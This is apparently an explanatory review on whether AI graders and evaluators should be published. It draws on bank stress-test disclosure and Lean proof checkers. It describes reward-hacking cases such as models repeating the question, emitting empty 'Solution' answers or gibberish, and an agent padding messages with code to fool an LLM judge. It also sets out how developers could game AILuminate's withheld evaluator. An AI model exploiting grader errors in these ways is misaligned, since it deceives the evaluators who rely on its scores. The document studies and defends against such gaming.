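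Several of his objections would apply even if no bank tried to game the test. Banks would object only to models that overestimated their losses, so each round of comments would tend to lower capital requirements. A long public review would slow changes to the models. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, creating what he called a "model monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same dangers.

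Barr also objected that the Fed was disclosing its models before asking whether it should. If the comments persuaded the Fed that disclosure was a mistake, it couldn't withdraw the details, just as no one can withdraw a grader's weights once they are published.

The Fed proposed to revise its models as well as publish them. Barr said the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. This is his largest figure, but it measures the effect of less cautious models, not gaming. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of the increase, though Barr doubted the offset would last. He complained that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much.

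### From the proposal to the final rules

On 4 February 2026 the Fed decided to keep the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments before calculating new ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), saying that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening, because banks would hold capital based on outdated risks.

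In April, Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees, accused the Fed of weakening the tests (*Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The Fed still ran the 2026 test, and in its hypothetical recession the banks lost more than $708 billion, but their total capital fell by only 1.6 percentage points and stayed above the minimum (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed had already frozen the buffers, so banks had less to gain than usual from gaming this test, and the results are weak evidence about the effects of disclosure.

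The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to a report in the Chinese financial press (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr voted against the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, went further and argued that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements. He would keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

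It is too early to tell whether banks will game the published models as Barr expects, and the theory doesn't settle the question. In the theory, full secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark for each bank. But the Fed has to apply common rules to very different banks, and in that case full disclosure can be better. The theory also assumes that banks simply pass or fail, while the real test sets the size of a buffer. Because the theory covers only a single test, it leaves out Barr's concern that public models will be slow to change.

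### A public test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The United States had already tried a financial stress test with a public formula. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), tested them with a model published in a regulation. Both companies were still passing in mid-2008. The government took control of them that September, and they eventually drew about $190 billion from the Treasury.

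Gaming could explain part of this failure. Both companies took on riskier mortgages during the housing boom, and they could calculate in advance how much capital the test would require for those loans. But they were also losing business to competitors that bought such mortgages, so they might have bought them even if the test had been secret.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) emphasise two other problems. OFHEO never updated the model's equations or coefficients while the test was in force, although the mortgage market was changing. It also tested the companies against a fall in house prices that was far too mild. Either problem alone would have made the test seriously underestimate the companies' losses.

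The case is therefore weak evidence that disclosure leads to gaming, but it supports Barr's concern about models that don't change. A disclosed model can still be updated, and a secret one could have used the same mild scenario. But changing a formula that is part of a regulation takes a formal procedure, so regulators have a reason to delay it. A published grader with fixed weights has a similar weakness. As chatbots change, their answers become less like those the grader was trained on, and its errors may grow even if nobody tunes to it.

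### From banks to AI graders

A developer that can't see the grader may suppress useful answers, much as a bank may avoid a useful loan for fear of failing a stress test. In some places, for example, tenants may lawfully withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, and a good chatbot for tenants would explain how. A company that can't see the tester's safety grader might worry that the grader would treat this explanation as advice to break a contract, and so train the chatbot to refuse. The tester may never notice the loss, because the useful answers never reach the grader.

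The tester could make the test easier, as Leitner and Williams suggest, for example by failing a chatbot only for clearly dangerous advice. This would work for a safety certificate with a pass mark, but a leaderboard has no pass mark to lower, and a small deduction can move a product down several places. The tester could deduct less for doubtful answers, but developers competing for first place would still have reason to avoid giving such answers.

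In this theory, the regulator hides the estimate for the investment a bank is considering. The equivalent for an AI grader is the score of the system a developer is about to submit. A developer with unlimited score access can already see that score, so in the theory's terms the tester has disclosed everything, even if the weights are private.

Even when developers can't check their scores in advance, secrecy deters gaming only if a bad result hurts them. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and a low score for one of them would have done it little harm. Under rules like that, a developer has as little reason for caution as the banks in the example with nothing to lose. The tester could make bad results more damaging by publishing the score of every submission, though this might also make small companies avoid the test or suppress useful answers.

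Hiding a grader can also encourage wasteful work. Leitner and Williams point out that if predicting the test is much cheaper than measuring real risk, a bank that can't see the test may put its effort into predicting it. A developer could similarly spend its budget training a copy of the hidden grader instead of finding out what tenants need. Publishing the grader would save that expense, but it could also lead developers to all tune to one grader, so that their chatbots share the faults it misses, as in Barr's monoculture.

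The theory leaves out some of what developers and their users would lose if a tester kept a good grader secret. The bank in the theory knows exactly what its assets are worth, so when the regulator hides its estimate, the bank relies on better information. A developer often can't tell which of two answers is better, which is one reason it uses a grader. Without access to a good grader, it may rely on a worse one. Tuning can also improve a chatbot, whereas the bank only chooses between assets whose quality it can't change.

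The banks' legal argument applies to few AI graders today, because a low leaderboard rank doesn't impose a legal duty on anyone. But if a government used a secret grader to decide which chatbots could be sold, a developer whose chatbot was rejected could reasonably demand to see how it was graded.

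## Whether a public grader can withstand optimisation

A supporter of publication can reply that tuning does harm only because graders make mistakes. If a grader were accurate enough, developers could optimise against it as hard as they liked and end up with better systems. Mathematicians already have graders this reliable for checking proofs.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Anyone can read the kernel's code and run it as often as they like, and AI systems can submit repeated attempts until the kernel accepts one. The same kind of search exposes the errors of a learned grader, but an attempt that Lean's kernel accepts is almost always a valid proof.

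On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read it all in a day, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
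2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Outsiders can repeat the last two checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, which anyone with about 100 GB of memory can check. The independent checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

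Even proof checkers have had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had not checked part of a certain kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. After another user reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction, Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour.

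This was one of several bugs that people found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at looking for them. Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI system try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. But the bugs show that a determined search can find errors even in a grader that has been reliable for years.

Lean's errors are much easier to deal with than those of a learned grader. If Lean accepts a proof of a contradiction, its checker definitely has a bug, and adding the missing check doesn't affect valid proofs. A learned grader's errors are harder to prove, and harder to remove without changing correct verdicts.

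### What exact graders leave open

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

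If a formal statement is accidentally false, nobody can prove it, so the mistake would probably come to light. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a system can prove it and get full credit. People have to read the statement to rule this out, which can take a long time. According to Xena, the formal statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post also notes that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent results, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

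Programmers have exact graders too, but these are usually tests that cover only some inputs. A program that calculates how much notice a landlord must give could pass ten tests by storing the ten expected answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders used for training, describes an experiment with tests that some wrong programs could pass. The training reward rose by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

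No exact grader exists for most of what a chatbot writes. A program could confirm that a statute cited by the tenant chatbot exists, but not that it applies to the tenant's case. A tester can still add exact checks to a learned grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a grader with such a check wrongly accepted 11.5% of answers that gave no final result, compared with 15.1% without the check. With 250 answers tested, that is a difference of only about nine answers.

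### How rare errors have to be

The harder the questions, the more accurate a grader needs to be. Suppose a system finds the right answer to a hard question once in 10,000 attempts, and the grader accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers. Over 10,000 attempts, the grader will accept one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so about 9% of the answers it accepts will be right. To raise this to 99%, the grader would have to accept only about one in every million wrong answers.

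Models can still learn from a grader that makes many mistakes, provided the mistakes are random, because random errors, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out over many examples. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models generally kept learning when the grader gave the wrong verdict on up to 40% of questions, although one Llama model collapsed at 30%.

Any learned grader will probably be wrong more than once in a million answers, especially when developers are searching for its errors. Instead of aiming for that error rate, researchers have tried to remove the errors that developers are most likely to find.

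### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack a grader and then retrain it on the answers that fooled it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Adv-RM, which finds these answers without human labels by using disagreement between the reward model under attack and a second reward model.

1. Train a language model to write answers that the target scores highly and the second model scores very low.
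2. Keep the answers that the target scores above an ordinary system's average for the same question, if the two reward models disagree about them unusually strongly.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same question, and label the ordinary answer as the better one.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new target from scratch.
5. Attack the new target in the same way, and repeat.

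In the first step, if the target's score is high enough, the language model's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is a number that Bukharin and colleagues set between 8 and 12. An average answer scores 0 on both reward models. Suppose λ is 10, and the language model writes an answer to a tenant that merely repeats the question. If the target gives this answer 1.2 and the second model gives it −0.5, the reward is 1.2 + 5 = 6.2. A good answer that scores 1.5 on both earns 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, so the language model learns to repeat questions.

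The method can miss errors that the two reward models share. If both give 2.0 to an answer that cites an irrelevant statute, the reward is 2 − 20 = −18. The language model then learns to avoid such answers, so the target never learns that they are bad.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking answer above an ordinary one but the judges preferred the ordinary one.

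| Target | Example of what it overrated | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Answers that repeat the question | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. In an experiment with real preference data, language models trained on a retrained grader's scores stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many training steps as those trained with an ordinary grader. In a separate experiment with a gold grader, the best quality the models reached was only slightly higher than with an ordinary grader. Adv-RM therefore seems to delay overoptimisation more than it raises peak quality.

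The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting systems worse, perhaps because the attacking answers were too alike.

The attacker could adapt to each retrained grader, so this was a stronger test than a fixed list of tricks. But the attacker searched only for readable text on which two reward models disagreed, the kind of error the retraining was meant to remove. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues doesn't require readable text or disagreement between reward models. They used it on Skywork graders that hadn't been retrained with Adv-RM, so the results don't show whether Adv-RM would have stopped it.

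### Ensembles

Another defence is to combine the scores of several graders, known as an ensemble. The tester can take their average, or can also subtract the standard deviation of the scores so that answers the graders disagree about lose points. With invented scores from three graders, three answers to a tenant might compare like this:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
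|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Repeats the question | 2.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| Cites an irrelevant statute | 1.50, 1.40, 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.42 |

Subtracting the standard deviation puts the sound advice ahead of the repeated question, which only one grader overrates. But the irrelevant statute still scores highest because all three graders overrate it. A developer who optimises against the ensemble will tend to find these shared errors.

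Bukharin and colleagues summarise earlier research, including 2023 studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles slow this kind of gaming but don't prevent it. Their own measurements help explain why. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), so penalising it mostly adds noise, but the correlation was −0.70 among answers written by the Adv-RM attacker. Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting very strange answers but is a poor guide to the quality of others. In training, Adv-RM did at least as well as either kind of ensemble.

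Asking one judge the same question several times is a poor substitute for an ensemble, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. On school mathematics problems, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters then accepted 87.6% of answers with no content, up from 12.8%. A 72-billion-parameter version accepted 50.9% on average across five datasets, down from 66.8%. The researchers introduced reasoning and voting together, so voting may not have caused either change.

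Lean's users also rely on several checkers, and the false Collatz proof had to exploit a different bug in each of two programs. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the relevant part of the design. Learned graders often share more than this, including their training data and the models they started from.

### Retraining against trivial answers

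Zhao and colleagues began their study after a training run collapsed. The model they were training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution". The judge accepted these even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

To fix this, they started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge called Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They then trained new judges, called Master-RM, on all 180,000 examples and tested them with ten answers that had no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution". None of the ten appeared in the added training data.

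| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (the 7-billion model trained on 160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (the 7-billion model trained on 180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader, and the additional examples removed most of the remaining errors. Master-RM agreed with human judgements about as well as Multi-sub RM (a kappa of 0.90 against 0.91), so the additional examples had little effect on its other verdicts. The largest judge in the table did worst, so a tester can't assume a more capable model will be harder to fool.

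The ten test answers were fixed, so they don't show how Master-RM would do against a developer who looked for new ones. Master-RM mostly resisted the strings from Li, Wu and Liu's searches, but they had found those strings by attacking other judges, so that result doesn't show this either.

Retraining the grader on empty answers also doesn't help it catch wrong answers that look right, such as the solution in Wang's experiments whose only mistake was in the last step.

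### Filters and repairs

A tester can also defend the grader by changing the system around it instead of its weights. Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight such defences, including filters for improbable text and prompts that warn the judge about manipulation. The most effective was re-tokenisation, which splits an answer's words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them, but it also made the judge much worse at grading honest answers. Asking another language model to look for attacks was a better compromise, though it requires an extra model call for every answer.

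About half of their attacks were fixed changes to an answer, which could not adapt to a defence. If a tester publishes a filter with its grader, developers can also check privately whether their answers pass, and keep searching until they find ones that do.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a grader that was repaired and then used in training again. Its developers first trained an agent on scores from the grader, which included an LLM judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which caused the judge to accept them by mistake. The developers added a general check on style and trained again, and the agent stopped exploiting the grader. This is better evidence than a test with old attacks, because the agent could have learned to exploit the repaired grader. But it covers only one kind of task and the training the developers ran.

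### What to measure before publishing

Before publishing a grader, a tester should have its own staff tune a system to it, using everything a developer would have after publication, including the weights, the prompt and a description of the defences. The tester fixes an optimisation budget in advance, and after tuning it records the grader's score and has people rate the same answers. Suppose a tester tries this on a chatbot with three graders, and before tuning the chatbot gets 6.0 from each grader and from people.

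| Grader | Grader's score after tuning | Human rating after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| B | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| C | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Grader A is the most vulnerable, because 1.9 points of its 2.5-point rise come from gaming. Grader C shows almost no gaming, but only because it barely responds to changes in the answers. A grader that gave every answer a 6 would be impossible to game, but it would be useless. The tester therefore needs both measurements to see that Grader B is the best candidate for publication.

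Ordinary accuracy tests don't show how well a grader withstands optimisation. Adv-RM raised a reward model's accuracy on the public test RewardBench only from 83.3% to 84.0%, yet training on the new reward model stayed useful for two to three times as long. *Gaia2* describes a preliminary check that requires few resources. Testers alter correct solutions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then see whether the grader responds correctly. This can find obvious faults, but it doesn't search for new ones.

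People should do the final ratings, since a language model may make the same mistakes as the grader. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Llama-Nemotron grader, human judges confirmed 83% of the successes and Llama 405B only 24%. Relying on the language model would have made the grader look much safer than it was. The human figure comes from about 50 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. A tester choosing between similar graders would need more comparisons.

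The tester should try several kinds of search, because a grader that resists one may fail against another, as the Qwen grader did in Tiwari and colleagues' tests. People should also rate answers at several points during tuning. If their ratings are still rising when the budget runs out, the tester knows only that the ratings would peak after more tuning.

A leaderboard needs another test, because uneven tuning can change the ranking even if every system improves. The tester could tune a weaker system heavily and a stronger one lightly, then check whether the grader still ranks them in the same order as people do.

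The budget for these tests is hard to choose. Training one Adv-RM attacker took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, and a large developer could use hundreds of times as much compute. Attacks also improve after publication, as they did against Lean's kernel, so a grader that passes the tests may still fail later.

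## Ways to combine an inspectable grader with a protected one

A tester can publish what outsiders most need to check its work and protect what developers would find most useful for tuning their models to the grader. There are several ways to do this, all of which require outsiders to trust somebody.

### Public design with private content

Truong and colleagues compare five existing tests with their ideal of private content and public design.

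| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, an American university admissions test | Private | Public, including studies of how well scores predict university grades |
| Face recognition test run by NIST, the American standards institute | Private photographs, which NIST often keeps secret even after the test | Mostly public, with reports on errors and demographic bias |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private questions and thresholds | Partly public |
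| Chatbot Arena | Changing prompts from visitors, but a public scoring formula | Mostly public |
| HELM, Stanford's benchmark | Public | Public |

The SAT and the NIST test come closest to the ideal, but both are easy to mark because most SAT questions have one right answer and NIST knows which photographs show the same person. Their success supports hiding the questions, but it doesn't show that outsiders would trust a hidden grader.

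The proposal also doesn't make clear how much of a grader would be hidden. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as private but list scoring criteria as part of the public design. A tester could satisfy both by publishing the rubric and validation studies while withholding the weights, prompt and thresholds.

They would also hide the method of adding up the results and the rules for reporting them, because companies can exploit both. But if Chatbot Arena had kept its reporting rules secret, outsiders would have found it harder to object that companies could test many private variants and publish only the best.

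Truong and colleagues mention two other drawbacks of secrecy, both from economic theory. Developers who share their scores can learn more about a hidden rule than those who work alone, so secrecy may favour whoever has the most partners. A hidden rule can also lead to worse verdicts than a public one if the tester doesn't know what developers believe about it.

Under this arrangement, outsiders have to trust the tester to follow its published design. A hidden grader might depart from its rubric on kinds of answers that the validation studies didn't include, and outsiders would have no direct way to find out.

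### AILuminate's withheld evaluator

MLCommons has put a similar scheme into practice with AILuminate, which tests whether chatbots give dangerous, illegal or otherwise harmful answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts secret, along with a reserve of replacements.

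The withheld evaluator combines the verdicts of several models. Ghosh and colleagues worry that a developer with the evaluator would use it as a guard model, which checks a chatbot's answers before users see them. The product could then block every answer the evaluator would fail. It would get a perfect score without any retraining of the chatbot, while still giving users the unsafe answers the evaluator misses.

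The evaluator is only partly secret. Ghosh and colleagues name the open models they considered for it, including the guard models LlamaGuard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma, and general models from the Llama and Mistral families. They withhold the final choice, the fine-tuning data and the method of combining verdicts. A developer could run all the named guard models on its chatbot's answers and block any answer that at least one of them flagged. This would block many harmless answers too, but the benchmark counts only unsafe answers, so unnecessary refusals wouldn't hurt the score. The developer therefore needs only a filter at least as strict as the evaluator, not an accurate copy of it.

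MLCommons also relies on rules. It doesn't let developers run the official test on demand, so they can't use it to search for high scores. It discourages techniques that raise scores without making a system correspondingly safer, such as training a chatbot to refuse the listed topics. Developers can advertise a result only for a system with the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a developer that breaks the rules. These rules address much of what secrecy can't prevent, but MLCommons can enforce them only if it detects violations.

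The assessment standard has since reached version 1.4. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) apply it in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* to answers that testers obtain with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The evaluator gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation.

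Maple and colleagues publish this rubric, the stages of the evaluation and the evaluator's error rates. They withhold the component models, prompts, thresholds and combination rule, because developers could use these to tune their systems to the evaluator instead of the standard. However, MLCommons doesn't test models that it uses in the evaluator, so readers can tell that none of the eight systems on the published list of tested systems is a component model.

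The published error rates show both the value and the limits of this openness. On a human-labelled sample, the evaluator passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, even a perfectly safe chatbot would have a reported unsafe rate of about 38%. The average reported rate was 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack. The labelled sample was probably harder to grade than the full benchmark, perhaps because it contained fewer plain refusals.

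Outsiders can notice this discrepancy because MLCommons published the figures, but they can't measure the evaluator's error rate on ordinary answers without access to it. Maple and colleagues offer authorised auditors and researchers access to the detailed evidence under controlled conditions. So far this access has included a member organisation's review of the attacks. Everyone else has to trust MLCommons and the reviewers it approves.

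MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmarks, as evidence that its approach lasts. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. But BenchRisk rates how well a benchmark guards against a list of known problems, and AILuminate's designers had worked through a similar list. The score shows that AILuminate has more protection than most benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tuned to it.

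### A public grader for development and a sealed one for ranking

A tester can also use two graders. It publishes the weights of one, which developers can use as much as they like, and ranks the finished systems with a second grader that it never shares. This keeps much of the value of publishing the weights, since small developers get a good training tool and outsiders can study at least one of the graders.

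Pombal and colleagues similarly propose that the organisers of translation contests divide the metrics into one group for development and another for evaluation.

Comparing the two graders can also reveal tuning. If both respond equally to real improvements, then:

- rise in public score = real improvement + gaming of shared errors + gaming of errors that only the public grader makes
- rise in sealed score = real improvement + gaming of shared errors

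Subtracting the protected grader's score from the public grader's shows how much a system gained by exploiting errors that only the public grader makes. Suppose a company spends six months tuning its tenant chatbot to the public grader, and people rate the same answers on the same scale.

| | Public grader | Sealed grader | Gap | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
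| April | 6.8 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| July | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

The gap between the public and sealed scores widened from April to July, a sign that most of the latest rise in the public score is gaming. But the sealed score also rose by 0.2 while the human rating fell by 0.1, because the two graders share some errors. By July, the gap shows only 0.8 of the 1.2 points of gaming. If the sealed grader overrated irrelevant statutes as much as the public one does, there might be no gap.

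The sealed grader therefore has to make different mistakes from the published one. To check this, a tester can subtract the human rating from each grader's score and see whether the remaining errors are correlated. This is more informative than correlating the scores themselves, because two good graders should agree about which answers are good. COMET and BLEURT scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.75 on individual translations, but that figure combines shared accuracy with shared bias. The tester should check tuned systems as well as ordinary ones, because tuning may bring out shared errors that ordinary answers rarely trigger.

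Using a different base model, different training data and different human raters should all help separate the two graders. But a grader that differs enough may be too inaccurate to use, as chrF was for ranking good translation systems. Pombal and colleagues warn that a clean separation is rare in practice.

A gap can also arise because the sealed grader undervalues a real improvement, such as clearer formatting. To allow for this, the tester can measure how the two graders' scores normally differ on systems that nobody has tuned to either one.

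Outsiders have to trust the tester to keep the sealed grader secret and apply it fairly. The tester also needs to limit feedback, for example as the Ladder does.

### Correcting a tuned system's score

Pombal and colleagues' correction, MINTADJUST, also uses untuned systems as a baseline. It estimates the score a translation would have received from COMET if the system that produced it hadn't been tuned to COMET.

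1. Take translations from one or more systems that nobody has tuned to COMET, and score each translation with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the tuned system's translations with the other metrics.
4. Use the model's predictions in place of the tuned system's actual COMET scores.

Suppose COMET gives a translation a score of 90, but three other metrics give it scores that usually go with a COMET score of 86. MINTADJUST replaces the 90 with about 86. It needs no human ratings, so a tester can use it in languages without them.

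Pombal and colleagues tested the correction, MINTADJUST, on Unbabel's Tower system at WMT24. Across eleven language pairs, average agreement with the human ranking was 0.828 with or without the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In comparisons between Tower and three leading commercial models, the correction raised agreement from 0.678 to 0.685. MINTADJUST beat every other method in five of the eleven language pairs, but the average gain was very small.

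Average agreement rose to 0.851 when the researchers used only metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, and to 0.866 when they also trained the correction on more systems. But a simple average of rescaled scores from the same metrics reached 0.846, so most of the gain came from the choice of metrics. The researchers found these combinations by trying several on the test data, so the gains may be smaller on other data.

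The correction fails when the other metrics share COMET's errors, because their inflated scores lead to an inflated prediction. It can also remove a real improvement that only COMET detects. Publishing the method would let outsiders check the calculation, but a developer could then tune to all the metrics in it.

### Rotation, commitment and later publication

A tester can keep a grader secret while it is in use and publish it once a new one replaces it. Outsiders can then inspect the old grader and rerun its verdicts, and developers no longer gain anything from tuning to its particular errors. The delay protects the current ranking, but outsiders may find an error only after people have relied on the results for a year.

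Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the tester has changed the grader to help a favoured company. A cryptographic commitment would solve this problem.

1. Before developers submit their systems, the tester puts the grader's weights, prompt, thresholds and software settings into one file, along with a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint.
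3. It grades the systems and stores their answers.
4. At the end of the year it publishes the file. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and rerun the verdicts on the stored answers.

Producing a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the tester can't swap graders without being caught. If the tester has used an off-the-shelf open model, the random string keeps developers from working out which grader it is by calculating fingerprints for likely combinations of model, prompt and settings until one matches.

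A commitment shows that the tester published the grader it chose in advance, but not that it chose well. The tester could privately try ten graders on existing chatbots and commit to the one that favours its partner. It could also refuse to publish the file at the end. Maple and colleagues recommend secure archives and timestamped submissions for a related purpose. These would at least let authorised reviewers check the evidence in a dispute.

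Another option is to choose the grader only after developers have submitted their systems. Truong and colleagues point out that leaving a rule undecided is different from deciding it and keeping it hidden. A tester could commit to five graders and pick one by public lottery after submissions close. Nobody could leak the choice in advance, and the tester couldn't influence it. But this would work only if the five graders made different errors, and developers' results would depend more on luck.

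### How quickly graders age

Many testers will have to replace their graders anyway. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well judges grade answers from newer models. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one, and had them answer difficult mathematics questions. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using three base models and three training methods.

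All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The decline came from ageing alone, because no developer had tuned a system to these judges.

The newer judges were nearly as good as the older ones at grading old answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. A tester could therefore regrade old systems with a new grader to put all systems on the same scale. Before switching, the tester should grade the same answers with both versions, because similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same ranking.

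Changing the questions can also make a grader less accurate. In 17 of 18 comparisons, Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they were trained on, by as much as 10.2 points. A tester that rotates its questions to prevent memorisation may therefore need to retrain its grader. AILuminate could have this problem, since MLCommons fine-tuned the evaluator on answers to the practice prompts and uses it to grade answers to the official ones. But both sets of prompts come from the same pool, so the effect may be small.

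A tester can save effort by training its existing grader further on new answers. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the grader's loss of accuracy on stronger models' answers for all three base models. But a grader trained from the old weights may also keep many of the old errors, so developers could practise for it on the published old version. Rotation protects best when each grader has a fresh starting point, but this also makes scores hardest to compare from year to year.

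### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a tester run private questions on a developer's model without showing the developer the questions or the tester the weights. The test runs in encrypted memory that even the computer's operator can't read. The hardware issues a signed report identifying the running program, and each side checks this report before releasing the key to its own data. The program sends out only the results both sides have agreed to share.

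Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE to run private tests in this way. It can also use a cryptographic method that lets the two sides compute the result together without revealing their data to each other. The team found that confidential computing added negligible overhead, while the cryptographic method was slower but still practical.

Google DeepMind has tried confidential computing on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a pilot in August 2026 with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks using Google Cloud's Confidential Space. Google couldn't see the test prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

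Confidential computing could close a gap in AILuminate's protection. MLCommons tests some systems through their developers' own services, which means sending those companies the prompts. Confidential computing can make a company technically unable to read the prompts, whereas an agreement can only forbid it to keep them.

A tester could put a private grader in the same protected environment. The signed report could then show that the grader matched the tester's published fingerprint and that the tester used it on every system. Outsiders would get this assurance without waiting for the tester to publish the weights.

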